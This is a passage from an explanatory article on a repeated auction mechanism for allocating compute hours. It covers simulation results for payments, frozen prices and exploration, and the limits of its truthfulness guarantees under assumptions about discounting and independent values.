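A further test in the two-budget setting separates the parts:

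| | Total value | Rank correlation of values and reports |
|---|---|---|
| Payments only | 92.6% | 0.304 |
| Payments and frozen prices | 90.7% | 0.320 |
| Payments, frozen prices and exploration | 89.3% | 0.341 |

Payments alone produced the highest total value, and each added safeguard lowered it. Dai and colleagues find this unsurprising, since freezing slows price updates and exploration deliberately departs from the best allocation. But the full mechanism gave the hour to the agent that truthful reports would have selected at the same prices in 53.5% of rounds, up from 45.9%. This effect on honesty is small, even though Dai and colleagues chose the setting because it makes manipulation of future prices easy to see.

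The length of the games may explain part of this. In the simple version, the theory prescribes 10-round epochs for a game of 1,000 rounds. With five agents and γ = 0.9, that is far too short for the bounds on loss and gain to rule out any misreport. The agents were also still some way from the near-truthful equilibrium. In the four single-unit settings, the simple version gave the hour to the same agent as truthful reports would have in only 54% to 68% of rounds.

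The predictive version raised total value in three of the four settings tested. The exception was again the two-budget setting, where a small price change switches many past winners from one budget to the other, so the search for a fixed point often reached its limit of 100 steps without settling. Each price update took between 31 and 173 milliseconds, compared with about 1 for the simple version, but this difference hardly matters if prices change once an hour.

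### When the assumptions are reasonable

The most demanding assumption is that agents are impatient, because γ applies to each round and rounds may be short. Google's chip market computes new prices about once a minute. Suppose five teams there each discount the future by 10% a day, which is very impatient for a business. Their γ per minute is then about 0.99993. For the bounds above to rule out a misreport of 0.1 even at the start of an epoch, the center would have to freeze the price for about 280 days. The bound on the gain is loose because it assumes a lie could win the agent every later round for free, so a shorter freeze might work in practice, though the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

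Research on sellers who learn what to charge suggests that the buyer must be somewhat impatient for this learning to work. *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (2013) proves that, whatever method the seller uses, some distribution of the buyer's values makes the seller's regret at least one twelfth of the sum of the buyer's discount factors. With γ = 0.9 that sum never exceeds 10, so the bound stays below 1 however long the game lasts. If the buyer doesn't discount, the sum is T, the number of rounds, so regret grows in proportion to T. The survey *Learning in repeated auctions* (2020) also concludes that a seller can learn the best price from a buyer whose discounting is geometric, but not from one that is patient enough. These results concern revenue, so they do not prove that a center maximizing total value faces the same limit.

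Dai and colleagues also assume that each agent's values are independent draws from a fixed distribution. This suits a stream of unrelated small jobs, but not a team with a deadline, whose value for an hour rises as the date approaches and drops once the work is done. The predictive version relies on the assumption even more, because it also treats past rounds as a sample of future ones. The simulations include a correlation between an agent's value and its consumption, which the theory excludes, but no dependence between rounds.

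The agents may have different distributions, which is an advance on earlier work. A mechanism by Steven Yin, Shipra Agrawal and Assaf Zeevi needs no payments, but it requires all agents to have the same distribution so that the center can detect a lying agent by comparing that agent's reports with everyone else's.

The center must also know each agent's consumption before it allocates the hour. In the two-round example, suppose A reports its value truthfully but claims its job uses 1 unit of electricity instead of 3. Its payment in round 1 falls from 9 to 5, and nothing in the mechanism discourages this lie. It is reasonable to assume the center knows consumption in advance if a job has a fixed number of chips and running time. If the center can only meter electricity afterwards, it needs a separate penalty for false estimates.

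The guarantee is weaker than DSIC or EPIC. Dai and colleagues prove that a *perfect Bayesian equilibrium* exists in which reports are nearly truthful. In such an equilibrium, no agent expects to gain by changing only its own strategy. This is not DSIC, because agents see all past reports and a rival could base its own reports on them, as bidder 2 did in the auction with open bids. It is also not EPIC, because exploration makes lying unprofitable only on average. An agent that later learned everyone's values, and that no test had taken place, might regret having been honest. Even in the equilibrium, agents may misreport near the end of an epoch. The regret bounds apply to this equilibrium, and the proof does not rule out other equilibria with larger losses.
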